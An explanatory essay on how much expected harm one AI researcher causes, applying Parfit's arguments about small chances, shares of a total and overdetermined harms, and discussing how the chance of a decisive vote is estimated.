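# The expected harm of one AI contributor: the chance of being pivotal times the stakes

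## The calculation and the excuse it answers

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are developing artificial intelligence (AI) that some of their own staff believe could kill everyone on Earth. Many people contribute to this work, and one moral question is how much harm a single researcher, engineer or laboratory should expect to do by taking part. The usual estimate multiplies the small chance that one contribution decides whether humanity dies out by the number of people who would die. People use this estimate to answer the excuse "my part is too small to matter".

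In September 2026 the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and called on other staff to rethink their work, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. People who believe something like this and keep working have various reasons. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an engineer who expects everyone to die but thinks that "their own actions don't affect that probability much". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, doubt that this explains most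 of what happens inside the laboratories, and attribute more of it to optimism and long habituation to risk. But the excuse needs an answer whether or not many engineers rely on it.

This excuse is easy to confuse with another, that someone else would do the work anyway. Elon Musk gave the second excuse when he said of AI and humanoid robots that "it's happening whether I do it or not". One commenter on the online appeal *Do you work at an AI lab?*, who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 50 percent, used the same reasoning to argue against quitting. The commenter argued that a replacement would be almost as good at the research and would care far less about the danger, so humanity is probably better off if the worried employee stays.

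The claim about smallness has a longer history outside AI. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, describes its general form: if enough people make a certain choice, they avoid or reduce a serious harm, yet no one person's choice seems to change anything. Her example is the effect of consumer choices on poverty and exploitation. It is easy to confuse what one person can change with what the whole group can. According to the appeal to laboratory staff, for example, catastrophe will not happen if "YOU, the reader" quit, but this is believable, if at all, only if all the readers quit.

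Many philosophers answer that a small chance of making a very large difference is a reason to act. Derek Parfit argued for this with the case of a nuclear engineer. Budolfson, in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against the versions of this answer that Parfit, Peter Singer, Shelly Kagan and others have defended.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, applied the calculation to AI in August 2025. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considered whether OpenAI should release GPT-5, a model then still unreleased, and looked for the largest chance of human extinction that anyone could accept from such a release. A chance of 10⁻³⁰ did not trouble him, since he takes a bigger risk of setting off a global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street. He then tried one in a million. With eight billion people alive,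 the arithmetic is

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 deaths.

One in a million is a test value here, not his estimate. He thinks current risk levels are well into double-digit percentages, though he also says nobody has reliable probabilities for the release of a new model.

### What an expected death is

The product is an expected value, the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains the idea with a walker who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 60 percent. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 to the walker in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Since 5 is more than 4, the walker should take the umbrella. The 4 is an average, and any single walk without the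 umbrella will be worth either 10 or 0.

The same goes for the 8,000 deaths, which are an average over the ways the world might turn out. On Häggström's assumptions, the release kills either nobody or eight billion people, and by far the most likely number of deaths is zero. His description of the 8,000 as "an awful lot of corpses" to build a product on is vivid but can mislead, because no possible outcome has 8,000 deaths. An observer wouldn't record that average over a long run of similar releases either, since the first extinction would end the run. The average is useful for comparing risks. If multiplying is the right way to weigh them, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is as bad as killing 8,000 people for certain.

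### Being pivotal

Whether one contribution "decides" the outcome is a matter of comparing two courses of history, one with the contribution and one without it. The contribution may be a single result or a whole career, so long as it stays the same throughout the comparison. The history without it includes whatever other people would then do, such as hiring a replacement. A contribution is *pivotal* when one of these histories ends in extinction and the other does not. If survival and extinction are the only results that count, there are four combinations:

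| With the contribution | Without it | Pivotal? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| extinction | survival | yes | *a* |
| survival | extinction | yes | *b* |
| extinction | extinction | no | *c* |
| survival | survival | no | *d* |

The chance of being pivotal is *a* + *b*, but the expected harm depends on *a* − *b*. The probability of extinction is *a* + *c* if the person contributes and *b* + *c* if they don't, so contributing changes the risk by *a* − *b*. Multiplying this *net change in risk* by the number of people who would die gives the *expected deaths* from the contribution.

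Suppose that *a* is three in a million and *b* is two in a million. The contributor has a five-in-a-million chance of being pivotal, but the net change in risk is only one in a million, so the expected deaths are 8,000. Another contributor, with *a* at one in a million and *b* at zero, is a fifth as likely to be pivotal but causes the same 8,000 expected deaths. If *a* is two in a million and *b* is three in a million, the contribution saves 8,000 lives in expectation. So a one-in-a-million chance of being pivotal does not by itself imply any expected harm.

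Statisticians draw the same distinction for medical treatments. Peña (2023), in *On the Probability of Immunity*, sorts patients into those whom a treatment harms (*a* in the table), those whom it benefits (*b*), those who die either way (the "doomed", *c*) and those who survive either way (the "immune", *d*). A randomized trial measures the average treatment effect, which *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) defines as the difference between the average outcome if everyone received the treatment and if nobody did. Peña points out that this average does not in general reveal how many patients the treatment helped or harmed, because a drug that saves some patients and kills as many others has the same average effect as a sugar pill. For human extinction, even the average can't be measured this way, because nobody can run the trial.

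The background probability *c* drops out of the subtraction, which helps to explain why the excuse sounds so reasonable. Let *c* be 10 percent, a round figure just under Hubinger's, and let the contributor add one in a million to it, with no chance of preventing anything. Expected deaths are 800,000,000 without the contributor and 800,008,000 with the contributor. That is an increase of one part in 100,000, which is fair to call tiny. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the "probability of necessity" as the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both did occur, and notes that the idea comes up often in lawsuits. Assuming that the choice to contribute is no clue to which of the four combinations is the real one, this probability is *a*/(*a* + *c*), or about one in 100,000, so if the catastrophe came, it would almost certainly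 have come without the contributor too.

All of that is true, but the expected number of deaths is still 8,000. To conclude that a small part of the danger is too small to matter, the engineer has to assume that a harm becomes negligible next to a far larger one. Few people would say this of 8,000 ordinary deaths in a country where millions die each year. It would be a better defence to say that the net change in risk is one in a trillion, or zero, instead of one in a million. But that is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence, and a low share of the total risk isn't evidence for it.

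### Harm, wrongness and blame

Whether an act is wrong is a separate question from how many expected deaths it causes, and whether the person who does it is to blame is a third. Häggström's essay has good examples of how loosely the first two can be related. He opens with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of a crash that kills all four people in the car. That is only 0.04 expected deaths, tiny compared with 8,000, yet the jump would plainly be wrong if the passengers refused. By contrast, Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not halt AI development for any extinction risk below 2 percent. Two percent of eight billion people is 160 million. Aaronson defends his figure by arguing that much else threatens humanity and that AI might save us from it. In the terms used above, he thinks that *b* is large as well,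 so his 2 percent is not a net change in risk.

Whether a risk is permissible depends partly on its benefits and, on many views, on consent. The taxi driver asks his passengers, but Häggström observes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has asked few or none of the world's eight billion people. An act with good expected consequences can also be impermissible, for example because it breaks a promise or makes the agent a party to something wrong. Discussing his own move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats whether work is permissible as a separate question from whether it does good on balance, though he thinks that for some people at AI companies it is both.

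Blame depends on a person's reasons as well as the act. Suppose two drivers jump the same raised drawbridge, one for the thrill and the other because a dispatcher swore it was shut. Their passengers face the same risk, but we would blame the thrill-seeker more. But Häggström, who lists "if we don't do it, then someone else will" among the probable motives of AI company leaders, adds that explaining a behaviour does not automatically excuse it.

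### From a company's decision to one employee's

Häggström's figure of 8,000 expected deaths is for a release, which a chief executive can order or call off but an employee cannot. Applying it to an employee requires at least one more probability, which may be small. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a release adds one in a million to the chance of extinction and that one engineer's refusal to work on it has one chance in a thousand of stopping it for good. The refusal then lowers the risk by one in a billion, or 8 expected deaths. If the release adds a full percentage point, the figure is 80,000. Real engineers also affect the risk in other ways, for instance by bringing a release forward or finding a flaw in it. Nobody can work out an employee's figure from the company's without knowing how the employee affects the company's risk. Dividing the company's total by its headcount does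 not help, because an equal share of the total need not be the difference one person makes to it.

A company that raises the risk can also employ someone who lowers it, so the company's 8,000 expected deaths do not determine whether a given employee does harm or good. Carlsmith says that, to a first approximation, a person who joins an institution should expect to strengthen whatever it is already doing, so joining a harmful one does harm, but that the particular work can outweigh this. He believes Anthropic is good for the world in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like, and he does not think his decision to work there depends on it. He knows people doing safety work at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there. One may disagree with him about those people and still accept the general point.

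### Where the estimate can go wrong

Written out, the estimate is short:

expected deaths = (*a* − *b*) × *N*,

where *N* is the number of people who would die. It has four parts, and each can fail on its own. The probabilities may be guesses with nothing firm behind them, in which case the product is a guess too, however exact it looks. The direction, meaning whether *a* is larger than *b*, may be wrong or unknowable. An engineer who is sure of mattering a little may have no idea which way. The stakes may be misstated, for *N* is eight billion only if the catastrophe kills everyone now alive and nobody else counts, and some writers use vastly larger numbers that include future people.

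The remaining assumption is that the probability should be multiplied by the stakes. Expected utility theory, on which a rational person always picks the option with the highest expected value, is the prevailing account of rational choice, but it has rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on those rivals (2022) lists risk aversion and infinite or unbounded value among the main challenges to the theory. Someone can therefore accept every number in the formula and still deny that a one-in-a-million chance of eight billion deaths is as bad as 8,000 certain deaths. Häggström gives the product very serious weight but will not declare the risk forbidden on that basis alone.

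## Parfit's argument against ignoring small chances

The best-known reply to the excuse that a chance is too small to matter began as a two-page letter to a journal. In *Correspondence*, Parfit (1981) answered two essays that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* had published in 1979, one by Frank Miller and Rolf Sartorius on population policy and the other by Allen Buchanan on the motivation for revolution. He read both as holding that an act utilitarian, who tries to produce the greatest expected benefit for everyone, should ignore very tiny chances. An act utilitarian who did so would have no reason to vote, support a revolution or contribute to many other public goods (goods, such as clean air, that people enjoy whether or not they helped to provide them).

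Tännsjö (2007), in *Social Psychology and the Paradox of Revolution*, quotes the relevant passage from Buchanan, who thought that if a revolution needs a certain number of participants, a rational individual would regard the chance of being exactly the one who makes up that number as negligible. Tännsjö thinks the philosopher Gregory Kavka makes the same mistake, but this seems unfair, because Kavka does not ignore the small chance. He multiplies it by the benefit, and thinks that even a huge benefit to everyone will then probably come to less than what the participant stands to lose. Suppose that a revolution would benefit ten million people and that one participant has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding it. The expected benefit then equals the average gain to a single person, which may well be too small to justify a serious risk of death.

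Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, expanded the letter into a section of a chapter on five mistakes in "moral mathematics". Ignoring small chances is the third mistake. This time his targets included the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl (1977), in *The Selfish Voter Paradox and the Thrown-Away Vote Argument*, calls the chance that one vote decides a presidential election negligible. He concludes that it is irrational to vote out of self-interest or for the effects of that one vote, and that a rational voter needs another kind of ethical principle.

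### The voting case

Parfit imagines an American presidential election between two candidates he calls Superior and Inferior. If Superior won, some Americans would lose, but the average American would gain. Parfit uses an estimate that a voter in a large swing state has one chance in 100 million of deciding the result. In his letter, he cites the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook for this figure. It is lower than some modern estimates, such as the 1 in 60 million that Gelman (2012) gives for the average voter in 2008.

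Let *g* be the average benefit to an American if Superior wins, and *k* the cost of voting. With 200 million Americans, the expected net benefit of a vote for Superior is

(200,000,000 × *g*) / 100,000,000 − *k* = 2*g* − *k*,

which is positive whenever *g* is more than half of *k*. If going to the polls costs ten dollars' worth of time and trouble, voting is worthwhile so long as Superior's victory is worth more than five dollars to the average American. Parfit says that he would have to be "pretty cynical" to doubt that it is.

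A selfish voter counts only their own gain, so *g* would have to exceed a billion dollars for a ten-dollar trip to be worth it. Parfit agrees with Meehl that such a person can't justify voting. They disagree about the voter who counts everyone's gain, because for that voter the large number of people affected roughly offsets the small chance of changing the outcome.

The voting case is simpler than the AI case in one respect. A vote for Superior cannot elect Inferior, so if the voter is right about the candidates, the whole chance of being pivotal counts in favour of voting. An AI researcher's work might either cause a catastrophe or prevent one, so some of the chance of being pivotal may count against doing it.

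### The nuclear engineer

Someone may object that it is irrational to think about such tiny chances at all. Parfit grants that this may be so when an act can affect only a few people. Perhaps nobody needs to worry about a one-in-a-million risk of accidentally killing one person. But he asks whether a nuclear engineer could dismiss the same chance of killing a million people, and he thinks that most of us believe not. The probability is the same each time, so its smallness cannot explain why we may ignore the risk to one person but not the risk to a million. The expected deaths do differ, from a millionth of a death to one whole death. (Häggström's test value for an AI release, the same chance of killing eight billion, comes to 8,000 times as much again.)

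The letter stops there, with the remark that if most of us are wrong about the engineer, "this needs to be shown". In the book, Parfit adds a point about repetition. Suppose that each of many components in a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance, on any given day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. With, say, a hundred reactors and a thousand such components in each, the world runs this risk 100,000 times a day and a million times in ten days. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in those ten days is

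1 − 0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63,

or 63 percent. After thirty days it is 95 percent.

The total risk depends on whether the individual risks are independent. If every component shared one hidden flaw, so that either all of them failed or none did, the chance of a catastrophe could stay at one in a million however many components there were. The same goes for a million people who each run a one-in-a-million risk of causing human extinction. If their risks are independent, extinction is more likely than not, but if they all depend on one common fact about AI, it may remain very unlikely.

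The number of people affected and the number of repetitions are separate reasons to take a small chance seriously, and they support different conclusions. Repetition turns a small chance into a large one. Someone who refuses on principle to consider small chances must still consider the whole series, where the chance of disaster is 63 percent, but need not accept that a one-in-a-million chance matters when it comes up only once. The engineer's decision is also seldom about a single day. A component that stays in place for forty years runs the daily risk 14,600 times, so installing it carries nearly a 1.5 percent chance of catastrophe, which nobody would call negligible. When one person takes a risk once, as an AI researcher might with a single contribution, the number of people affected is the only one of the two reasons that applies.

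Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, appeals to averages to defend multiplying the chance by the stakes. He says a 0.002 percent chance of saving a million lives is equivalent in expectation to saving 20, because someone who took the gamble repeatedly would save an average of 20 lives per gamble. So if an option is not worth 20 deaths, it is not worth a 0.002 percent chance of a million deaths. The long-run average is a good reason for someone who will take many such gambles, but the equivalence needs other support if someone takes the gamble only once or if it could end in extinction.

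### Whether any chance is too small to count

The argument from the engineer can be set out like this:

1. If a one-in-a-million chance of causing deaths is negligible merely because it is small, then it is negligible however many people might die.
2. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people is not negligible.
3. So a one-in-a-million chance is not negligible merely because it is small.
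4. Where we may neglect such a chance, this is because the stakes are low.
5. So when the stakes are very high, "no chance, however small, should be ignored".

Step 3 follows from the first two, and it is enough to answer an employee of an AI laboratory who thinks one in a million is too small to bother with. Step 5 is a much stronger claim, because it covers every probability, however low, while the engineer case concerns only one. A person who ignores all chances below one in a trillion can agree with everything Parfit believes about the reactor. Step 4 does not justify step 5 either, because it concerns one-in-a-million chances, and an extremely low probability might be a good reason to ignore an outcome even when the stakes are high. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that several proposals in decision theory tell people to ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes,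 and that this policy avoids several hard problems. For example, someone who believes certain duties are absolute can still make decisions under risk by ignoring very small chances of violating them.

Step 5 needs a further premise, that the weight of a possible harm is always its size multiplied by its probability. Parfit could assume this in 1981 because the dispute was over what an act utilitarian should do, and someone who has agreed to multiply can't skip a term merely because one of its factors is small. So his reply to Buchanan works. But if someone doubts that we should multiply, the engineer case doesn't require them to do so for every probability.

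If the stakes of human extinction are eight billion lives, much of this dispute makes little practical difference. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, and Häggström's 10⁻³⁰ to almost nothing, so including them would seldom change a decision. The strong claim causes trouble when the stakes are vastly larger, but a more modest claim is enough for most purposes. Broome says in *A Small Chance of Disaster* that a small chance of disaster "may be the most important consideration" in a decision, and that for climate change we can't tell whether it is without judging how bad the disaster would be.

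An engineer who considers a risk may still decide to take it. Parfit wants the engineer to include the chance in a calculation, and that calculation should also include the electricity the reactor will generate.

Another worry about step 2 is that our judgment about the engineer may depend partly on the engineer's job. The public relies on nuclear engineers to think about unlikely failures in their own reactors. Parfit does not discuss this duty in making the argument, and his comparison changes the person's role along with the number of victims. Anyone could be the person who might kill one other, but the person who might kill a million is an engineer. If an engineer learned that a valve had a one-in-a-million chance of killing one maintenance worker, we might well expect the engineer to consider that chance too.

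To test how much the engineer's duties matter, we can imagine someone who lacks them. Suppose a hiker notices a fault in a pipe outside a reactor's fence, and a five-minute phone call would remove a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths. The hiker has no professional duty and did not create the danger. I think most people would still consider it wrong to walk on because the chance is so small. So the engineer's duties are not the only reason it is wrong to ignore such a chance, though they may explain why we would ask the engineer for months of redesign and the hiker only for a phone call. A researcher who trains a dangerous AI model is more like the engineer than the hiker, but it is less clear which of the two a payroll employee at the same company resembles.

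### Why an equal share is the wrong number

People often estimate one person's part in a joint result by dividing the result by the number of participants. Parfit calls this the Share-of-the-Total View, the first of five mistakes he describes. In one of his examples, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners in a shaft, and the weight of four people on a platform would raise the lift and save them. Four people are ready to go. A fifth could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people without help. On the share view, the fifth person should join, because a fifth of the hundred miners is 20 lives, which is more than ten. But joining is clearly the wrong choice, since the other four would save the miners anyway and the ten would die.

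Dividing credit equally can also make a contribution look too small. Suppose only three others are available, and a fourth person could save fifty people by going elsewhere. The fourth person's share of the rescue would be 25, so the share view implies that it is better to leave, even though the hundred miners would then die.

| Other rescuers available | Share from joining | Lives saved alone elsewhere | Total saved by joining | Total saved by going elsewhere |
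|---|---|---|---|---|
| four | 20 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| three | 25 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

Parfit tries to repair the view by counting how joining changes other people's shares. A fifth rescuer gets a share of 20 lives but cuts each of the other four shares from 25 to 20, a total loss of 20, so the fifth contributes nothing. When all four rescuers are needed, each is credited with their own 25 lives plus the 75 that the other three could not have saved without them. Each then counts as saving all hundred miners, so the total is no longer divided. The repaired view compares what happens if a person joins with what happens if they don't, the same comparison that defines being pivotal.

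Suppose that 10,000 AI contributors together bring about human extinction. The average share is 800,000 deaths. Each person's marginal effect is zero if the project would have gone ahead without any one of them, but eight billion deaths if it needed every one of them. The average share is the same in both cases, so a contributor can't use it to work out which case they are in.

This comparison also makes the excuse "someone else would do it anyway" relevant to the estimate. Parfit imagines that he can save either J's life or K's arm, and that someone else will certainly save J if he does not. He should save K's arm, because J will live either way. By the same reasoning, a researcher may add nothing to the danger if the laboratory would otherwise immediately hire someone just as good.

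### When nobody is pivotal

On Parfit's view, a replaceable researcher may still act wrongly, because an act that harms no one may be wrong if it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He imagines that X and Y shoot him at the same moment, and that either shot alone would have killed him. Neither is pivotal, because the other's bullet would have killed him anyway, so the formula assigns each of them zero expected deaths. Parfit gives the name "Second Mistake" to the belief that only the effects of a single act can make it wrong. That belief implies that neither X nor Y acts wrongly, which is absurd. Parfit holds that they both act wrongly because together they kill him.

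A low estimate of expected deaths therefore does not show that a contributor is doing nothing wrong. Their chance of being pivotal may really be one in a trillion, or zero, and they may still be doing wrong as part of a group. This does not mean that every contributor is doing wrong. X and Y presumably mean to kill, which affects how we judge them, but few AI researchers mean to cause extinction. Real shooters can also seldom be sure that the other will hit. If Y misses one time in ten, X's shot adds 0.1 expected deaths, so the ordinary calculation of expected harm already counts against firing.

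Parfit counts only the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Without this limit, the group could include Fred Astaire, who had no part in the killing, because the victim would also have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently. The definition works for the two shooters but is less helpful for a large workforce. With five people on the miners' platform and four needed, any of the ten possible pairs could have made the rescue fail by staying away, and Parfit admits that there is then no single smallest group. Likewise, if a laboratory needs 900 of its 1,000 staff, any 101 could stop it by leaving, and the definition does not settle which 101 to hold responsible.

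When a benefit is overdetermined, Parfit holds that someone who believes enough people are already helping has no moral reason to join in. He states this rule only for benefits. A parallel rule for harms would be hard to accept, since it would excuse X for firing whenever X knew that Y was about to fire. In *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, Petersson argues that each shot belongs to the set because it is causally related to the death in some way other than making a marginal difference, and that this causal relation, rather than mere participation, may be what makes the shot wrong. If so, an employee whose code runs in the dangerous system is more responsible than one who merely works in the same building.

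But even a person who does the killing may be innocent. In another of Parfit's cases, X has tricked Parfit into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life, but only by an act that also kills Parfit immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks that Y should do it and that X is the real murderer, since Parfit would have lived if X had acted differently. On Chappell's reading, both X and Y act wrongly if Y would have killed Parfit even without the poison.

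We can ask a researcher who says that someone else would build dangerous AI anyway whether they would still build it if nobody else would. Two rival laboratories might each sincerely answer that they would stop if the other did. If each could see the other stop and would follow in time, either could prevent the catastrophe by stopping first, so both are pivotal.

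## How the chance of a decisive vote is calculated

In Parfit's example, a voter has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. Other estimates range from roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹. In *Casting the Decisive Vote* (2023), Toby Ord traces both extremes to a single model. The mistake that produces them is also easy to make when estimating any harm that many people cause together.

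### Voters as coin tosses

In the binomial model, as statisticians call it, every voter tosses a coin. The coins all have the same bias, and no toss affects any other. If the coins are fair and the number of voters *n* is large and even, the chance of an exact tie is about

√(2 / (π*n*)).

For 100 million voters, this comes to about 1 in 12,500. The chance is this high because the tosses nearly cancel out, so each candidate's total typically differs from 50 million by only about 5,000 votes.

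If each coin instead has a 50.5 percent chance of landing for the favourite, the favourite can expect 50.5 million votes. A tie would require a shortfall of 500,000 votes, a hundred times the typical error. The probability of that is about 10⁻²¹⁷⁶, which is smaller than with fair coins by a factor of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰.

Jason Brennan, a philosopher who denies that there is a duty to vote, modeled each voter as a biased coin in *The Ethics of Voting* (2011). In his example, as described in Barnett's *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020), 122,293,322 voters, the number in the 2004 presidential election, each have a 50.5 percent chance of supporting a candidate whose victory is worth $33 billion to the public. The expected value of one vote for her is $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰. Barnett calculates that if the chance is exactly 50 percent, the same vote is worth more than a million dollars.

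To find the fault in the binomial model, Barnett calculates the underdog's chance of winning. The race is close, so an upset should be quite possible. But under the model, the probability that the underdog wins or ties is below 9 × 10⁻²⁶⁵³, about the chance of a one-in-a-million event happening 442 times in a row. Even with only 500,000 voters, the probability is less than one in a trillion. If the model were right, anyone with a decent poll could predict the winner of almost every election.

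When a forecast gives the favourite 50.5 percent of the vote, each voter's chance of voting for the favourite is still uncertain. The polls may be off by two points, or a scandal may move millions of people the same way in the last week. Errors about individual voters mostly cancel out in a large electorate, but an error that affects all voters at once does not.

Brennan's *On the Probability of Being Decisive* (2012), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, defends his use of the model against the statistician Andrew Gelman. Brennan says that most papers on the subject use some version of it and that he has not seen Gelman explain where they go wrong. He also thinks it silly to reject a model just because it gives a tiny number. He is right about that, but the model's treatment of upsets is a better reason to reject it.

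Gelman, Katz and Bafumi had also already published an explanation of the kind Brennan wanted. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004) criticises the fair-coin version for treating votes as independent, an assumption the biased version shares. Vote shares are not appreciably less uncertain in large states than in small ones, as they would be if votes were independent. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in the 2000 presidential election. If it behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its vote share would vary only about a sixth as much as Vermont's, since the square root of 38 is about 6.2.

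They tested the explanation by simulation. They took presidential votes by congressional district from 1960 to 2000, removed the national swings, and randomly assigned the districts to imaginary states to remove any state or regional pattern. The typical winning margin, as a percentage, hardly shrank with the number of voters in the real elections, but in the shuffled data it shrank with the square root of that number, as it would if votes were coin flips.

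Ord also cites the 1985 election in Victoria, Australia, where nearly 2.5 million people voted and control of the upper house depended on a single vote in one province. Ord says that under Brennan's model, events like this should not have happened in the lifetime of the universe.

### From a forecast to a probability

A better method starts with a forecast of the vote share that admits how uncertain it is. Let *f* be the probability density of one candidate's share, which measures how thickly the probability lies around each possible result. With *n* other voters, the possible shares are 1/*n* apart, so each exact result takes up 1/*n* of the scale. The chance that the others tie is therefore about

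*f*(0.5) / *n*.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the candidate will get between 47 and 53 percent and considers every result in that range equally likely. A probability of 1 is spread over a width of 0.06, so the density is 1/0.06, or about 16.7. With 100 million voters, the chance of a tie is 16.7 in 100 million, or 1 in 6 million. If the forecaster can only narrow the range to 40 to 60 percent, the density is 5 and the chance is 1 in 20 million. These answers differ by a factor of about three, while the answers for the two coins differ by more than 2,000 orders of magnitude.

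Doubling the electorate halves the chance of a tie if large elections are no easier to forecast than small ones. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi found that this is nearly true across a range of electoral systems. In their data, the chance of a decisive vote is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^0.9, where *n* is the number of voters. This is much closer to 1/*n* than to the 1/√*n* expected if each voter flipped a fair coin.

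The effect of a vote also depends on what the voter would otherwise have done. If the other votes are tied and officials would break the tie with a coin flip, a vote raises the candidate's chance of winning from one half to certainty. With the forecaster's figure of 1 in 6 million, voting for the candidate therefore adds 1 in 12 million to the candidate's chance of winning compared with staying at home, and the full 1 in 6 million compared with voting for the opponent. The result is nearly the same if the number of other voters is odd, because a vote can then turn a one-vote defeat into a tie, which gives the candidate a one-half chance of winning. Published formulas often differ by a factor of two because they use different comparisons. For someone deciding whether to contribute at all, the relevant comparison is with staying at home.

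### Recounts

Brennan raises a practical doubt about all such calculations. Counting machines make errors, and when a result is very close the losing side goes to court, so judges or officials may choose the winner. This can make it seem that one vote never decides an election.

But a vote can still change the chance of winning a recount, or of avoiding one. Suppose that there are 1,000 consecutive vote totals at which the result would go to court, and that the candidate's chance of ending up in office climbs evenly from 0 to 1 across them. One more vote inside this zone adds only a thousandth to that chance. The final total is, however, a thousand times as likely to fall somewhere in the zone as to hit any particular number. Multiplying the two gives

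1,000 × *f*(0.5)/*n* × 1/1,000 = *f*(0.5)/*n*,

the same as before.

The candidate's chance of winning need not rise evenly across the disputed zone. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi prove the general result by adding up the increases in that chance from each extra vote, which must total 1 because the candidate is sure to lose below the zone and sure to win above it. Their proof requires the forecast's uncertainty to be wider than the zone, so that every vote total inside the zone is about equally likely. In their example, the zone extends half a percentage point either side of a tie, and the forecast is accurate to about two points.

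### Two American elections

An American presidential candidate needs 270 electoral votes to win, and most states award theirs as a block to whoever wins the state. A vote therefore decides the presidency only if the state's block is necessary for victory and the state would otherwise tie. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimated both probabilities a week before the 2008 election, from state forecasts based on the latest polls, and multiplied them. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the states where a vote was most likely to matter, the chance was about 1 in 10 million. The average for all American voters was 1 in 60 million.

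Pierre-Antoine Kremp repeated the calculation for 2016 from an election-day forecast. For each state, he counted the simulated elections in which neither candidate could reach 270 without it. Within that group he took the average margin in the state and its spread, fitted a bell-shaped curve with fat tails, and read off the height of the curve at a margin of zero. The height is the probability of a tie, as in the formula above. These are some of his results:

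| State | Chance that its block is necessary | Chance of a tie if it is | Chance that one vote decides the presidency |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 4% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Pennsylvania | 17% | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Texas | 11% | 1 in 90 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| California | 61% | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 7 billion |
| Oklahoma | 3% | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 30 billion |

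California's block was necessary more often than any other state's, but its voters had almost no chance of deciding the election because nobody expected California to be close. A voter in New Hampshire was about 7,000 times as likely to cast the deciding vote. The estimates at the bottom of the table are less reliable than those at the top because they depend on the far tail of the curve, where there is little data to fit.

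No single vote has ever decided a presidential election, so these estimates can't be checked directly against past cases. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, argue that forecasting models can use data on ordinary elections to improve such estimates. They put the chance of a decisive vote in a close election like that of 1992 at about 1 in 10 million. Near misses provide another check. Barnett describes researchers who count each election won by fewer than 100 votes as one hundredth of a decisive vote. By the same method, the more than 500 congressional elections of the past century with margins under 1,000 votes would count as about half a decisive vote. If the coin model with its small known leads were right, hardly any elections would have been that close.

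### Why the size of the electorate cancels

Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, combine this probability with a benefit that also grows with the population. If *N* people live under the winner and each gains *b* on average from the better candidate, the total benefit is *bN*. Write the chance that a vote brings it about as *K*/*n*, where *K* is larger the closer the race. The expected benefit of voting is then

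(*K*/*n*) × *bN* = *Kb* × (*N*/*n*).

*N*/*n* is the number of inhabitants per voter, which is much the same in a small country as in a large one.

In a race where each candidate can expect 47 to 53 percent of the vote, *K* is about 8.3 for voting rather than staying at home, which is half the density worked out earlier. If a third of the inhabitants vote and the better candidate is worth $10 to each inhabitant, one vote gives other people an expected 8.3 × $10 × 3, or about $250. This amount is the same whether the country has three million inhabitants or 300 million.

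A larger population does not make voting more worthwhile for Parfit's selfish voter, but the argument also works for voters who are only partly altruistic. Edlin and colleagues consider a voter who cares about a stranger's dollar only a tenth as much as their own. The $250 is worth $25 to this voter, so voting makes sense if it costs less than that. They think many people do vote for roughly this reason, and cite a 2001 British survey in which 66 percent of respondents thought political activity was a good way to benefit groups that people care about, while 25 percent thought it was a good way to benefit themselves and their families. They concede that other theories might explain turnout just as well, but the calculation does not depend on why people actually vote.

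Barnett applies similar reasoning to Brennan's $33 billion candidate. If the chance of making or breaking a tie is at least one divided by the number of citizens, a vote for her is worth at least $134.92 to the public. Brennan says he can accept either answer. If single votes matter as much as Gelman thinks, badly informed votes matter too, and Brennan would conclude that most Americans have a duty not to vote.

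### Ord's lower bound

All these estimates require a forecast. Ord shows how to find a minimum for the chance of a decisive vote using only the number of voters and the underdog's chance of winning. He assumes that the voter's probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak, so that results never become more likely as they get further from it.

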